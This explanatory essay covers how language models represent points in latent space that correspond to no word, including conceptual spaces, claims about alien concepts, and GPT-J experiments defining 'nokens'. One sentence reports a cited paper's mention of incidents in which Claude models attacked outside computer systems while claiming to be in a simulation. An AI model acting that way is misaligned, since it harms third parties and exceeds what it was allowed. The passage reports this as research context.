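# Decoding unnamed points in latent spaces: can models communicate concepts that have no word?

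## Points, words and the spaces that models learn

A latent space is the space in which a trained neural network represents its inputs and the intermediate results it computes from them. Each representation is a list of numbers that marks a point in the space. A language model takes in and produces words, but in between it computes with points in a space of hundreds or thousands of dimensions. A small number of these points correspond to words, and the rest have no name in any language. Researchers in interpretability (the study of what goes on inside trained networks) want to know whether the unnamed points mean anything, and whether a model could communicate such a meaning to a person or another model.

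### Lists of numbers

A vector is a list of numbers in a fixed order. Two numbers locate a point on a sheet of paper, and three locate a point in a room. The same arithmetic works for 4,096 numbers, though nobody can picture the result. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) traces the idea of giving words coordinates to the psychologist Charles Osgood, whose group in 1957 scored words for pleasantness, intensity of emotion and degree of control. "Heartbreak" scored 2.5, 5.7 and 3.6 respectively.

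Models now learn the scores through training, which relies on an observation linguists made in the 1950s that words used in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings. Someone who reads about sautéing "ongchoi" with garlic, and doesn't know the word, will guess that it is a leafy green, because spinach and chard appear in similar sentences. Word2vec, an influential program from 2013, automates this reasoning. It first gives every word a random vector. When "apricot jam" appears in a text, it shifts the vectors for "apricot" and "jam" slightly towards each other, and shifts "apricot" away from a few words picked at random, such as "Tolstoy" and "matrix". After enough text, words used in similar contexts end up with vectors that are close together.

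Language models learn similar vectors for similar words in a slightly different way, because they are trained to predict the next word. Quanta Magazine's *How ‘Embeddings’ Encode What Words Mean — Sort Of* gives the example of "I hired a pet sitter to feed my ...", where "dog" and "cat" are both likely and "chair" is not. A model that has to make many such predictions does better if its vectors for "dog" and "cat" are similar.

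### A space with two colour words

A latent space of colours could have two coordinates, the amount of blue light and the amount of green light, each running from 0 to 10. Its vocabulary could have two words, "blue" at (8, 2) and "green" at (2, 8).

The distance between them is the ordinary straight-line distance, √(6² + 6²), or about 8.5. The other common measure is cosine similarity, which compares the directions in which two vectors point from the origin and ignores their lengths:

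cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Here a · b is the sum of the products of matching coordinates, and |a| is the length of a. The result is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. For "blue" and "green" it is 32/68, or about 0.47.

The two measures can disagree. A dark blue at (4, 1) and a blue-green at (5, 5) are almost equally far from "blue", both a little over 4 units away. But the dark blue has a cosine of 1 with "blue", because it differs from "blue" only in brightness, while the blue-green has a cosine of 0.86. People who work with words mostly prefer the cosine. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin, where vectors count how often a word appears near "pie", "data" and "computer", "information" has a cosine of 0.996 with "digital" and 0.018 with "cherry".

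A direction is a difference between points. Going from "blue" to "green" means adding (−6, +6). Adding half of that step to the dark blue at (4, 1) gives (1, 4), a dark green. So a direction found between one pair of points can make the same kind of change from a different starting point. In the famous example with words, the vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", lands close to "queen". Jurafsky and Martin add that the nearest word to the result is usually one of the three that went into the sum, so the program has to explicitly exclude those, a caveat that popular accounts tend to omit. The sum itself lands on a point that belongs to no word, and "queen" is the nearest word after the exclusion.

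Directions can also carry unexpected information, such as a word's first letter. *Mapping the semantic void*, a December 2023 essay by Matthew Watkins, describes 26 directions in GPT-J, an open language model from 2021, with one direction for each letter of the alphabet. The direction with the highest cosine similarity to a word's vector matches the word's first letter 98% of the time. Subtracting enough of the "I" direction from the vector for "icon" leads GPT-J to answer that "icon" does not begin with I.

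Interpolation means moving in small steps from one point, a, to another, b, and inspecting the points between. Each point is (1 − λ)a + λb, with λ rising from 0 to 1. Quarter steps from "blue" to "green" give (6.5, 3.5), (5, 5) and (3.5, 6.5).

Steering means adding a vector to a running network's activations, the vectors it holds while it processes an input, and observing how its behaviour changes. If a paint machine were holding (4, 1) halfway through a job and an engineer added (−3, +3), the machine would pour dark green instead of dark blue. *The Latent Space*, a survey by Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), describes how Zhang and Viteri extracted a vector from a language model's activations and injected it again later, which made the model reason step by step with no prompt asking for this and no further training. Steering provides causal evidence that a network uses a pattern, because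 adding the pattern changes what the network does. Finding the pattern in the coordinates only shows that the information is there.

The blue-green at (5, 5) is an unnamed point, meaning that no word in the vocabulary has it as its vector. A speaker of the two-word language could call it "blue" or "green", which would be equally wrong, or use more words and call it "halfway between blue and green". An English speaker could call it "turquoise". Whether a point has a name therefore depends on the vocabulary as well as the point. Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Xeno-Interpretability* that Russian has separate obligatory words for lighter and darker blue, where English has one.

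Some unnamed points stand for nothing. Adding the full step (−6, +6) to the dark blue gives (−2, 7), which would be a colour with a negative amount of blue light, and no such colour exists. Much of the difficulty in this subject comes from telling meaningful points like (5, 5) apart from meaningless ones like (−2, 7) in spaces that nobody can look at.

The toy example is easier to interpret than a learned space because someone chose what each of its axes means. The individual numbers in a learned vector usually have no clear interpretation, and the features that can be interpreted tend to lie along directions that involve many coordinates.

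### Token embeddings, activations and text embeddings

The word "embedding" covers several objects that behave differently.

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and looks up one vector for each, called the token embedding. This embedding doesn't depend on context, so "mouse" has the same one in sentences about cheese and sentences about computers.

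The vector then passes through the network's layers, and each layer adds corrections to it. Mabrok (2026), in *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models*, writes this as a running sum. At each position, the layer adds one term that it computes from the vectors at various positions in the text (attention) and another that it computes from the vector at that position alone. The vector at a given layer and position is called an activation. Since the corrections depend on the surrounding words, the activations for the two kinds of mouse diverge. The computation returns to words only at the last layer, where the model takes the dot product of the activation with a stored vector for every token in the vocabulary, turns these scores into probabilities, and uses them to choose the next token.

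Pierucci and colleagues note that a single model contains many latent spaces, because each layer has its own. To interpret a list of 4,096 numbers, one has to know which layer it came from.

A text embedding is one vector for a whole passage. Search engines use such vectors to find documents that resemble a query. *Neurograf v1* (2026), which presents a family of language models built mainly for Romanian, makes embeddings by averaging the final-layer activations over all the tokens of a text and scaling the result to length 1, so the dot product of two embeddings equals their cosine similarity. It then trains the model further for this task on about 1.2 million pairs of related texts. This contrastive training pulls the vectors of related texts together and pushes those of unrelated texts apart. According to *Choosing a Text Embedding Model* (2026), most modern embedding models for sentences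 and for search are made this way. The procedure turns text into a vector but includes no step for turning a vector back into text.

### Autoencoders

An autoencoder is a network that learns to compress its input and then reconstruct it. An encoder g turns the input x into a short list of numbers, the code g(x). A decoder f turns the code back into something of the original size, f(g(x)). Training adjusts both to make the average difference between input and output as small as possible. The remaining difference is the reconstruction error, usually measured by squaring the difference at every coordinate, adding up the squares and averaging over all the examples. For an image of three pixels with brightness 0, 1 and 1 that comes back as 0, 0.8 and 0.9, the squared error is 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.05.

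A short code forces the network to keep whatever helps most in rebuilding the input. If the code were as long as the input, the network could copy everything across and learn nothing about the data.

Michelucci (2022) demonstrates this in *An Introduction to Autoencoders* with a standard collection of 70,000 handwritten digits. Each image has 28 × 28 pixels, or 784 numbers. With a code of 16 numbers, the decoder returned images in which a person could nearly always recognise the original digit, and with 64 the images were much better. With 8, the decoder got some digits wrong, returning a 4 as a 9 and a 2 as something like a 3.

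A person who saw only the decoder's 9 would have no reason to suspect a mistake. Only a comparison with the original 4 reveals it. The decoder returns a picture for any 16 numbers, including numbers that no image ever produced, such as the midpoint between the code of a 4 and the code of a 7. For that midpoint, there is no original to compare with the picture, so the reconstruction error, the one quantity that training limited, is undefined. Every attempt to decode an unnamed point has some version of this problem.

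In practice, pictures often look sensible at such in-between points. Yu and colleagues attribute this to how image models learn. The latent spaces of these models descend from the variational autoencoder, a type of autoencoder whose training also smooths the space between codes. Training for good reconstruction ties the layout of the space to the visual signal. In such a space, points along a straight line between two codes decode to a plausible series of images. A language model learns to predict the next token, and this goal does not explicitly constrain the geometry of its activations. Success with pictures is therefore at best a reason to try the same method with text.

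### How few of the points are words

GPT-J has 50,257 tokens, and each token embedding is a list of 4,096 numbers. For GPT-3, each list has 12,288. The tokens are isolated points that make up a tiny fraction of such a space. The midpoints between pairs of GPT-J's tokens alone number about 1.26 billion, or some 25,000 for every token. Even if each of the 4,096 coordinates could take only two values, rather than the far larger number it can take, the space would contain 2^4,096 points, a number with 1,234 digits.

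The tokens are not spread evenly either. *Mapping the semantic void* reports that nearly all of GPT-J's tokens lie between 0.9 and 1.1 units from their common average, and almost none lie near the average. Much of this shell-like pattern would appear in any random cloud of points in a high-dimensional space, as commenters on the essay pointed out and Watkins acknowledged in a note.

Activations also occupy only a small part of their space. Mabrok estimated the number of independent ways they vary in six models of 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters (small by current standards), and got 1–3% of the number of dimensions in the space. If this holds in larger models, a point chosen at random will almost certainly be one that the model never produces in normal use, more like (−2, 7) than (5, 5). A straight line between two distant activations may also leave the region where activations occur.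 Mabrok shows that straight-line interpolation closely approximates a path within the region only over short distances.

Mabrok also tries to measure how much the vocabulary leaves out, using the gap between the scores of the two most likely next tokens. Where the gap is small, no single token captures the state with confidence. Adding tokens would help very little. If activations vary along 50 dimensions, halving the average squared distance between a state and its nearest token takes about 33 million times as many tokens. The mathematics is sound for single tokens, but a state far from every token may still have a good description in several words. For example, a model that has just processed "I hired a pet sitter to feed my" may well be split between "dog" and "cat", and the phrase "dog or cat" describes that split.

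### Three questions about an unnamed point

A network will compute something from any vector of the right length, so an output alone doesn't show that a point has content for the model. Better evidence would be that neighbouring points give related results, or that the model's behaviour changes predictably with the point's position.

Pierucci and colleagues separate designation, which is picking out an internal structure reliably by its coordinates or by a procedure, from interpretation, which is saying in human concepts what distinction the structure encodes. "The point (5, 5)" designates the blue-green, but a person who had never seen the axes would learn nothing about its colour from that phrase. Researchers can locate a structure inside a model, switch it on and off and record the effects without being able to say what it represents.

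Sending a point's coordinates is not enough to share it with another party. Quanta Magazine compares embeddings to positions on a map that refer only to one another and not to any territory, and two models generally have different maps. Word2vec can produce different vectors from the same text on two runs because it starts from random positions. For a point to serve as a shared referent, both parties have to pick out the same thing, and one has to convey something about it that the other can use.

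## What counts as a concept without a word

The blue-green at (5, 5) has no name in the two-word colour language, but it is easy to describe. Other unnamed points may be impossible to describe. The claim that models have concepts without words could refer to either kind of point, and each would require different evidence.

### From missing words to missing concepts

In the mildest case, a concept has no word but is easy to paraphrase. Before English had the word "mermaid", a sailor could have described a creature with a woman's upper body and a fish's tail. Pierucci and colleagues give mermaids, centaurs and chimeras as examples of new combinations of familiar parts that remain easy to understand. People constantly invent such combinations and coin words only for the ones they need often.

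A lexical gap is a distinction that one language has words for and another does not. For example, Russian has separate words for lighter blues (*goluboy*) and darker blues (*siniy*). Winawer, Witthoft and colleagues (2007), in *Russian blues reveal effects of language on color discrimination*, tested whether this distinction affects perception. They showed people three blue squares and asked which of the lower two matched the one on top. When the shades were close, Russian speakers answered 124 milliseconds faster if the lower squares fell on opposite sides of the goluboy–siniy boundary. The advantage disappeared when they silently rehearsed a string of digits during the task, and English speakers never showed it.

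*Russian blues reveal the limits of language influencing colour discrimination* (Martinovic, Paramei and MacInnes, 2020) used the same task with more trials for each pair of colours and did not replicate the speed effect between the two blues. Russian speakers were faster only at the boundary between light blue and green. The 2007 result may have occurred because dark blues are harder to tell apart, which would have slowed comparisons within the siniy category.

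In a 2007 study, Winawer and colleagues numbered 20 blues from lightest to darkest and had Russian and English speakers sort them. On average, Russian speakers put the boundary between goluboy and siniy at 8.7, and English speakers put the boundary between "light blue" and "dark blue" at 8.6. English has no single word for either category, but its speakers drew nearly the same boundary using two-word phrases.

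Language models can pick up from text the distinction Russian makes between goluboy (light blue) and siniy (dark blue). Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, gave GPT-4 the numerical codes of 330 colours and a list of 15 colour names to choose from. In Russian, it divided the blues roughly as people do. Its usual answer was goluboy for 33 of the colours and siniy for 18, while Russian speakers usually chose goluboy for 26 and siniy for 29.

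Labels may also change the space that a network learns. *How language modulates color perception in a brain-constrained deep neural network* compares a simulated network that learned colours without labels with one that also learned Russian-style labels. When the blues had separate labels, the average number of neurons specific to a single shade of blue rose from 26.4 to 29.1. The greens shared one label, and the number of neurons that responded to more than one shade of green rose from 6.1 to 15.8.

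Some things can be described only at great length. Suppose someone tosses a coin for each of those 330 colours and keeps the ones that come up heads. The resulting set is definite, and anyone with a chart could apply it. But usually the only way to convey it is to go through the colours one by one. There are 2^330 possible sets, a number with 100 digits, and far too few short descriptions to cover them. In any fixed binary code, fewer than one set in 500 has a description even 10 bits shorter than the full list of 330 yes-or-no answers.

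The most radical kind of concept without a word is a distinction that no human concept captures. Pierucci and colleagues use the term "xeno-representation" for a distinction that a model represents and uses but that people cannot adequately relate to their own concepts. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) has a similar category of "alien concepts", but excludes machine concepts that people could come to understand through effort, a good translation or a good explanation.

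People can distinguish smells that they can't describe. Most people can recognise the smell of a particular house but could say little about it beyond whose house it is. Pierucci and colleagues note that the ease of naming odours varies sharply between languages. They also cite a learned map of odours that preserves the similarities people perceive, although its dimensions have no everyday names. So if people can't describe something in words, that doesn't prove that no human concept fits it. People learn many concepts from examples, and researchers can try the same approach with concepts they find in machines.

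### Concepts as regions

In the cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors's theory of conceptual spaces, a concept is a region, so no single concept sits at the point (5, 5). The dimensions of the space stand for qualities such as hue or size, and a point stands for one particular object. As Hernández Conde summarises the general idea in *A case against convexity in conceptual spaces*, an object falls under a concept if its coordinates lie inside that concept's region. "Blue" is then all the colours that count as blue, and (8, 2) is only the most typical of them.

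One way to draw the regions is to assign every point to the nearest typical example. With "blue" at (8, 2) and "green" at (2, 8), the boundary runs through all the colours with equal amounts of blue and green light, including (5, 5). If the language gains the word "turquoise", with (5, 5) as its typical example, the new region covers every colour whose amounts of blue and green differ by less than 3, so (6, 4) becomes turquoise and (7, 3) stays blue.

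But (5, 5) also belongs to the colours of medium brightness, the colours with equal amounts of blue and green, and the colours within one unit of (5, 5). These are different concepts that include the same point, so anyone who decodes the point into a single phrase has chosen one of them, often without noticing. To find out which one a network uses, a researcher has to try other points and see where the network's behaviour changes. If (6, 4) leads to the same behaviour as (5, 5) and (7, 3) does not, "turquoise" is a better description than "medium brightness".

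The directions that interpretability researchers study also need a threshold to pick out a set of states. Pierucci and colleagues give the example of "states in which the refusal direction exceeds threshold t", which are all the states on one side of a flat boundary.

*Reasoning about Categories in Conceptual Spaces* states, "Not any old region can serve as a category". Gärdenfors mainly requires the region to be convex, meaning that if two points are in it, every point between them is too. The coin-toss colours fail this test badly. *What are natural concepts?* (Douven and Gärdenfors, 2019) adds that natural concepts are the cells of an optimally designed similarity space. A good design, roughly, suits a creature with limited memory that must learn concepts from a few examples.

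Convexity is a contested requirement, and some cases from language models are hard to reconcile with it. Engels and colleagues, whose work Pierucci and colleagues mention, found that models arrange the days of the week in a circle. The average of two days on opposite sides lies near the centre, where there is no day. A region that contains all seven days and nothing else therefore can't be convex, even if each day's region is.

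Conceptual spaces also help to make sense of a non-human concept, because whether one point lies between two others depends on the space. Cases that form one compact region in a model's space could look unrelated to a person. Pierucci and colleagues imagine a feature that responds to a misleading promise in conversation, a musical cadence that ends on an unexpected chord, a legal exception that alters how a rule reads, and a branch near the end of a program that alters its output. The phrase "an overturned expectation" roughly covers all four. If the model's region were narrower than the phrase, people would apply the phrase to cases that the model excludes, and they might have no better one.

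### Counting descriptions

Pierucci and colleagues try to show mathematically that there is room for such concepts. Their argument is about an idealised network whose activations can take infinitely many values:

1. A description is a finite string of symbols. Ordinary language, formulas and computer code all qualify.
2. Finite strings are countable, meaning that one can put them in a numbered list, with the shortest first and strings of equal length in alphabetical order.
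3. Each string describes at most one property of the network's internal states, so the describable properties are countable too.
4. A property amounts to a set of states, namely the states that have it.
5. The sets of states are uncountable. No numbered list can contain them all.
6. Some properties therefore have no description.

The fifth step follows from a theorem of Georg Cantor. Given any numbered list of sets of states, we can pair each set with a different state, set 1 with state 1, set 2 with state 2, and so on. We can then build a new set that includes each state exactly when its paired set leaves it out. The new set differs from set 1 over state 1, from set 2 over state 2, and from every other set on the list in the same way, so the list is incomplete.

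The reasoning is valid but not specific to neural networks. It applies equally to sets of points on a ruler, so it doesn't by itself show that a network contains alien concepts. It also doesn't separate people from machines, since a machine that describes its own states in finite strings faces the same limit.

Pierucci and colleagues assume a function from descriptions to properties, so their conclusion holds for any one fixed scheme of description, but it doesn't produce a property that every scheme would miss. Hamkins (2022), in *Every countable model of arithmetic or set theory has a pointwise-definable end extension*, points out that a similar argument about real numbers fails because it takes such a function for granted. That argument concludes that some real numbers must be undefinable, because there are uncountably many real numbers and only countably many definitions. But the axioms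 of set theory hold in some mathematical structures in which every object, including every real number, has its own definition. The real numbers in such a structure still count as uncountable there, because the structure contains no function that matches each definition to its object.

They concede that most sets of states are arbitrary groupings that the network does not use. On their account, an internal structure counts as a representation only if it systematically tracks some regularity and plays a reproducible part in the network's computation or output. They also concede that the counting argument covers all possible sets, and that it is an empirical question whether any of the undescribed ones are representations in this sense.

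They also concede that a real network has finitely many states, because it stores its numbers with limited precision. With N states there are 2^N properties, and each can be described by listing the states that have it. Every property is therefore describable in principle, but some need much longer descriptions than others. If a network stores 4,096 coordinates at 16 bits each, N is 2^65,536, a number with 19,729 digits. Describing an arbitrary property takes about one yes-or-no answer per state, which is far more than anyone could write down.

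This concession weakens the argument more than Pierucci and colleagues acknowledge. The properties that matter are the ones the network uses, and these can't be arbitrary, because the network has to compute them from its weights (the numbers that training adjusts). GPT-J has about 6 billion weights, which take up about 12 gigabytes at 16 bits each. Together with a short note on where to look and what to measure, the weights fully specify any distinction that GPT-J makes. So every distinction it uses has a description of roughly that size, though people may lack a description they can understand.

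### Locating a structure without understanding it

Pierucci and colleagues distinguish designation (locating a structure) from interpretation (saying what it means). This distinction still holds despite these problems, and is the more useful part of their paper. For example, the 12 gigabytes of weights designate everything in GPT-J without interpreting any of it.

Words can serve as mere coordinates in the same way. A set of vectors spans a space if weighted sums of them reach every point in it. "Blue" and "green" span the two-dimensional colour space, and the blue-green at (5, 5) is half of "blue" plus half of "green":

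0.5 × (8, 2) + 0.5 × (2, 8) = (5, 5)

This looks like an interpretation. But the impossible colour at (−2, 7) also has a recipe, which is "green" minus half of "blue":

(2, 8) − 0.5 × (8, 2) = (−2, 7)

The arithmetic works whether or not the resulting point corresponds to a real colour. "Half blue and half green" helps a person only because she knows how colours mix and because that point does correspond to a colour.

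If GPT-J's 50,257 token embeddings span their 4,096-dimensional space, every unnamed point in that space is a weighted sum of token vectors. This doesn't show that every point can be expressed in words, because a typical sum needs thousands of tokens, many with negative weights, and nobody can say what -0.3 times "Tolstoy" contributes. The sum isn't unique either. Any 4,096 tokens with independent vectors (none is a weighted sum of the rest) can produce the point, and the vocabulary is large enough for 12 such groups with no token in common, so two people could describe the same point exactly without sharing a word. An interpretation should at least let its reader predict something about how the model will behave at or near the point, and only a computer can do that from a list of weights.

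Pierucci and colleagues set three criteria for a candidate xeno-representation. Researchers must find the structure reproducibly across a defined set of contexts. They must show through interventions that it affects the model's computation or behaviour. The structure must also remain stable while the available methods of interpretation explain it only weakly or inconsistently, for example when different methods produce different labels for the same direction.

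The causal criterion has the most developed test. A researcher adds to the candidate structure, or replaces it with a reference value, and compares the model's outputs on the same input with and without the change. Any large enough change will affect the output, so the researcher also tries random directions of matched size. Pierucci and colleagues advise choosing the candidate and the outcome in one round of experiments and testing them on fresh data in another, because a search through thousands of structures is bound to turn up some striking coincidences. The outcome doesn't have to be meaningful, as long as the researcher measures it consistently. For example, it could be whether the first and fifteenth words of a reply both contain the letter "a".

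A clear description of a feature can mislead if no one has tested whether the feature affects the model's computation. Pierucci and colleagues cite experiments by Menon and colleagues with sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations down into features people can inspect. Some of these features matched interpretable properties of the input but had little effect on the computation.

The criterion that no stable human description exists is the weakest, because meeting it depends as much on the methods used to look for a description as on the model. A structure can meet it simply because nobody has looked hard enough. Pierucci and colleagues acknowledge that something with a clear causal role may later turn out to have an ordinary interpretation. A candidate is therefore only provisionally alien, and it becomes more credible as more good attempts to describe it fail.

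Their best-known illustration concerns points between two concepts. People readily recognise affection, ambivalence, indifference and dislike as lying between love and hate, but they recognise nothing between love and Gödel's second incompleteness theorem (a result in logic about the limits of what formal systems can prove about themselves). But if a model represents love and the theorem as points in the same space, interpolation gives a point at every step between them, including the midpoint.

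Pierucci and colleagues say that the existence of a point halfway between love and Gödel is not interesting in itself. It would matter if the point lay in a stable region, took part in later computation, and changed the model's output systematically. They imagine that as researchers steer a model from love towards Gödel, its descriptions of relationships focus first on consistency and limitation, and later on self-reference. They don't run the experiment, although others have measured how language models respond to points between the vectors of ordinary words. The halfway point may also not mean much, because a straight line between distant activations can leave the region where activations normally occur. Even if the imagined result appeared, "love described in terms of consistency and self-reference" would be a fair start on describing the point.

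The paper proposes a research programme and reports no confirmed xeno-representation. It lists nine hypothetical kinds within a single model and seven across groups of models, with names such as "latent attractor" and "mycelioid". At least one of the nine, the "echoid", does not meet the definition. It makes distant positions in a text more likely to share some feature of spelling, which Pierucci and colleagues admit people could describe completely. They also discuss real incidents in which Claude models attacked outside computer systems while stating that they were in a simulation, and warn against treating these as evidence of a xeno-representation.

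People who think models have alien concepts can explain the lack of cases. Most interpretability methods begin with a human concept, such as refusal or sentiment, and look for its counterpart in the model. Researchers usually judge methods that begin without labels by whether people can label the results. A search like this would find familiar concepts even in a model full of unfamiliar ones. This is a fair criticism of the search, but it isn't evidence that the unfamiliar ones exist. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* uses the term "explanatory optimism" for the opposite conjecture, that neural networks have few or no alien concepts, or none that are vital to their behaviour. Some version of this conjecture appears to be a precondition for interpretability research, so researchers have a practical reason to assume it whether or not it is true. Neither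 side has settled the question with evidence.

### Could anyone recognise an untranslatable concept?

The philosopher Donald Davidson raised a more basic difficulty in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974). He argued that nobody could ever be in a position to judge that others had concepts radically different from their own.

Davidson closely ties having a set of concepts to having a language. Speakers whose languages translate into each other can share the same concepts, so radically different concepts would require a language that nobody could translate into ours. He then asks what could show that it was a language at all. To hear a noise as an assertion, a listener has to credit the speaker with fairly complex beliefs and intentions, and it is hard to see how anyone could do that without understanding what the speaker says.

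The listener also has to start by assuming that the speaker is right about most things. If a friend with good eyesight looks at a passing ketch and calls it a handsome yawl, the sensible conclusion is that he uses "yawl" differently, not that he has misjudged where the mast is. Without this assumption, the listener could not tell odd beliefs from odd meanings. Successful interpretation therefore always finds a great deal of agreement, and a listener who finds none has no evidence that the speaker means anything.

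Davidson considers a way around this. Suppose English speakers can translate Saturnian, and Saturnians can translate Plutonian, but nobody can translate Plutonian into English. He asks how the English speakers would know that a Saturnian was translating anything. If the Saturnian appeared to tell them so, they would have good reason to wonder whether they had understood correctly.

Davidson also rejects the idea that an alien set of concepts is one that fits the facts in its own way. He replies that to fit all the facts is just to be true, so alien concepts would have to yield a language that is "largely true but not translatable". He doesn't think we can understand truth in a foreign language without translating it into our own.

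Similarly, it is unclear why a structure in a neural network should count as a concept, rather than just a part of the machinery, if no one can put any of its content into human terms. An engineer can measure and change the oil pressure in a car engine, with reproducible effects, but oil pressure isn't one of the engine's concepts.

Causal tests answer part of this. Davidson's listener has to work from what speakers say and do, but a researcher can change one internal state of a network and observe the effect. If shifting that state in a certain direction reliably changes which tool a model chooses, and shifts of the same size in random directions don't, then the network uses the distinction that direction marks, whether or not anyone can translate it. But this shows only that the network draws a distinction, and the oil pressure passes a similar test. To call the distinction a concept, one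 would want to know what it tracks across many situations, and finding that out is already a step towards interpreting it.

Davidson still accepts that a language may contain predicates with no counterpart in some other language, as long as these gaps are local and the surrounding language translates well. Language models meet this condition because they learn mostly from human text, answer in languages such as English or Russian, and have many internal structures that researchers have already matched to familiar concepts. A handful of uninterpreted directions in such a model would be a local gap. Davidson's argument rules out, or at least makes impossible to recognise, a model whose entire system of concepts is inaccessible to people.

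Other philosophers think that even this concedes too much to Davidson. Hernández Iglesias, in *Esquemas y rudimentos*, objects that Davidson's principle of translatability is incompatible with how people learn languages and how languages evolve, though he doesn't defend conceptual relativism either. A three-year-old's English has no translation of "mortgage", but the child can learn the concept later. Likewise, people may be able to learn a concept that they can't express today, perhaps with the help of a newly trained word.

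This makes it very hard to establish that a concept is untranslatable rather than just untranslated so far. Every experiment on a candidate adds facts, stated in ordinary language, about which inputs activate it, which structures lie close to it and what changes when researchers suppress it. Together, these facts begin to form a description. Pierucci and colleagues reply that such facts could accumulate indefinitely without giving a compact answer to what the structure represents. They may be right, but the structure would then resemble the coin-toss colours, which people can describe at great length, more than something beyond human concepts.

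## What language models make of points between words

A language model can define most ordinary words, so we can test how it interprets an unnamed point by putting the point where a word would go in a prompt and asking for a definition. Matthew Watkins did this with GPT-J in a series of essays from 2023 and 2024. The definitions were fluent, odd and very repetitive, and it is unclear what they show.

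### Asking GPT-J to define a noken

A noken, short for "non-token", is a vector in a language model's input that isn't the embedding of any token. In *Mapping the semantic void*, Watkins replaced one token's entry in GPT-J's embedding table with a chosen vector, then prompted GPT-J with "A typical definition of '...' is", putting that token in place of the dots. The network then processes the noken exactly as it would a word.

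The idea came from work on first-letter directions. Subtracting a little of the "H" direction from "hatred" left GPT-J's definition intact ("a strong feeling of dislike or hostility"), but subtracting much more produced "a person who is not a member of a particular group". Large steps in random directions had the same effect on other words. The effect seemed to depend on the distance from the centroid, the average of all the token embeddings.

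Watkins then sampled 100 random points at each of 112 distances from the centroid, from 0.018 to about 22,000. The themes changed with distance, as if the space had shells:

| Distance from the centroid | Typical definitions |
|---|---|
| 0 | "a person who is not a member of a group" |
| 0.5 | members of groups and organisations |
| About 1, where nearly all tokens lie | mostly group members, with some definitions about authority, states of being or the ability to do something |
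| 2 to 200 | small, round, flat or pointed things, holes, animals, plants, pieces of metal or cloth |
| Beyond 500 | members of a group with something in common |

Some themes were strangely specific, such as the British royal family and people who are not Jews. The definitions varied most at distances of 5 to 10, well outside the region where the tokens are. Watkins tentatively called the pattern a "stratified ontology" and asked readers for explanations. One commenter guessed that these distances might be typical of concepts that take several tokens to write, such as "spotted salamander".

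### Around and between words

Unnamed points close to a word, or on the line between two words, are more likely to mean something than random ones.

*Mapping the semantic void II* follows straight lines from the centroid out through the embeddings of ten words. The embedding of "broccoli" lies about 1 unit from the centroid, but GPT-J defined points on its line as a vegetable or plant from about 0.53 units to about 145 units out. Closer in was a narrow band where the definition was "a person who is a member of the British Royal Family". Closer still, and also beyond 145 units, GPT-J gave its usual definitions about members of a group. So a point in the right direction can be more than a hundred times as far from the centroid as any word and still get a word's definition.

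Moving sideways, at a constant distance from the centroid, destroys the definition much sooner. Watkins added random vectors of various lengths to the same ten embeddings. Traces of the original definitions survived even after steps of 4.6 units, but those steps also led away from the centroid. When Watkins rescaled the results to the word's own distance from the centroid, almost nothing of the definition remained more than 1 unit from the word. Most of the region where tokens lie produces generic definitions. Of 1,000 random points at roughly the tokens' distance from the centroid, 94% got a definition about group membership, being able to do something, making something or being in some state.

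Two typical tokens are about 1.4 units apart, so the midpoint is about 0.7 from each, where both tokens' definitions should be fading. Watkins divided the line between each pair of the ten words into tenths and asked the model for a definition at every step. From "radio" to "laundry", the model defined the first four points as "a broadcast medium that uses electromagnetic waves to convey information". It defined the midpoint as a licensed broadcast station, the next point as "a place where people go to buy or sell things", and the one after that as "a place where clothes are washed".

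Most pairs switched like this near the middle. Pierucci and colleagues imagined a gradual passage from love to Gödel's theorem. The closest example in these essays is the line from "broccoli" to "transistor", which had a hard border. At some other borders, the definitions were unrelated to either word, such as a piece of wrapping paper between "DNA" and "trumpet".

A few of GPT-J's outputs appeared to blend the meanings of the two words. The output for the point between "purple" and "trumpet" described a showy flower, "trumpet-shaped, usually red or purple", and the one between "Laos" and "trumpet" described an instrument "used in the traditional music of Laos and Cambodia". These are the most interesting results in the series, but they are a handful of examples from 45 pairs.

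The method exaggerates how sharp the borders are because Watkins always took the most probable next token (a "temperature" of 0). If the probability of a radio definition fell gradually from 60% to 40% while that of a laundry definition rose from 40% to 60%, the printed definition would still switch all at once.

### A model always answers

GPT-J produces a definition whatever vector goes into the prompt, because it can only continue the text, and a definition is the likely continuation. A fluent definition is therefore no evidence that a noken has content.

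After publishing the first essay, Watkins ran a control with nothing between the quotation marks, and GPT-J gave the definition "A person who is a member of a group."

*What’s up with all the non-Mormons?*, from 2024, extends the experiments to fifteen other open models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Mistral, OpenLLaMa and StableLM families, the largest with 12 billion parameters. Watkins sampled 50 points at each of several distances. Group membership was by far the most common theme. Of the sixteen models, counting GPT-J, eight produced the same sentence word for word, which described someone who doesn't belong to the Mormon church. Watkins saw this as an unexpected kind of universality across models.

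But two of the eight also gave that exact sentence for the empty string. The base version of GPT-4, which had no chatbot training, defined the empty string as "a person who is not a member of the clergy" under eleven different wordings of the prompt. With more random sampling, or other wordings, it also gave definitions about small round objects and making holes. So the themes that seemed to belong to particular shells of the space can appear when there is no noken. They look like default definitions that a model gives when it has no word to define.

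Glitch tokens support this. They hardly ever occurred in the training text, so a model learns almost nothing about them. GPT-3 defined one of them, " SolidGoldMagikarp", as "a person who is not a member of the dominant culture".

Commenters suggested two ways the defaults might arise. One proposed that the model attends to the word to be defined, gets no information from it, and continues with whatever is generally likely in a definition. Another blamed the low temperature. Each word of "a person who is not a member of the Church of England" is an obvious continuation of the words before it, so always choosing the likeliest token can lead to a very specific sentence with no basis in the input. Both suggestions are plausible and testable, but the commenters didn't report any tests.

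Others pointed to layer normalisation, a step that rescales a vector to a standard size before a layer reads it. In its basic form it is

LN(x) = (x − m) / s

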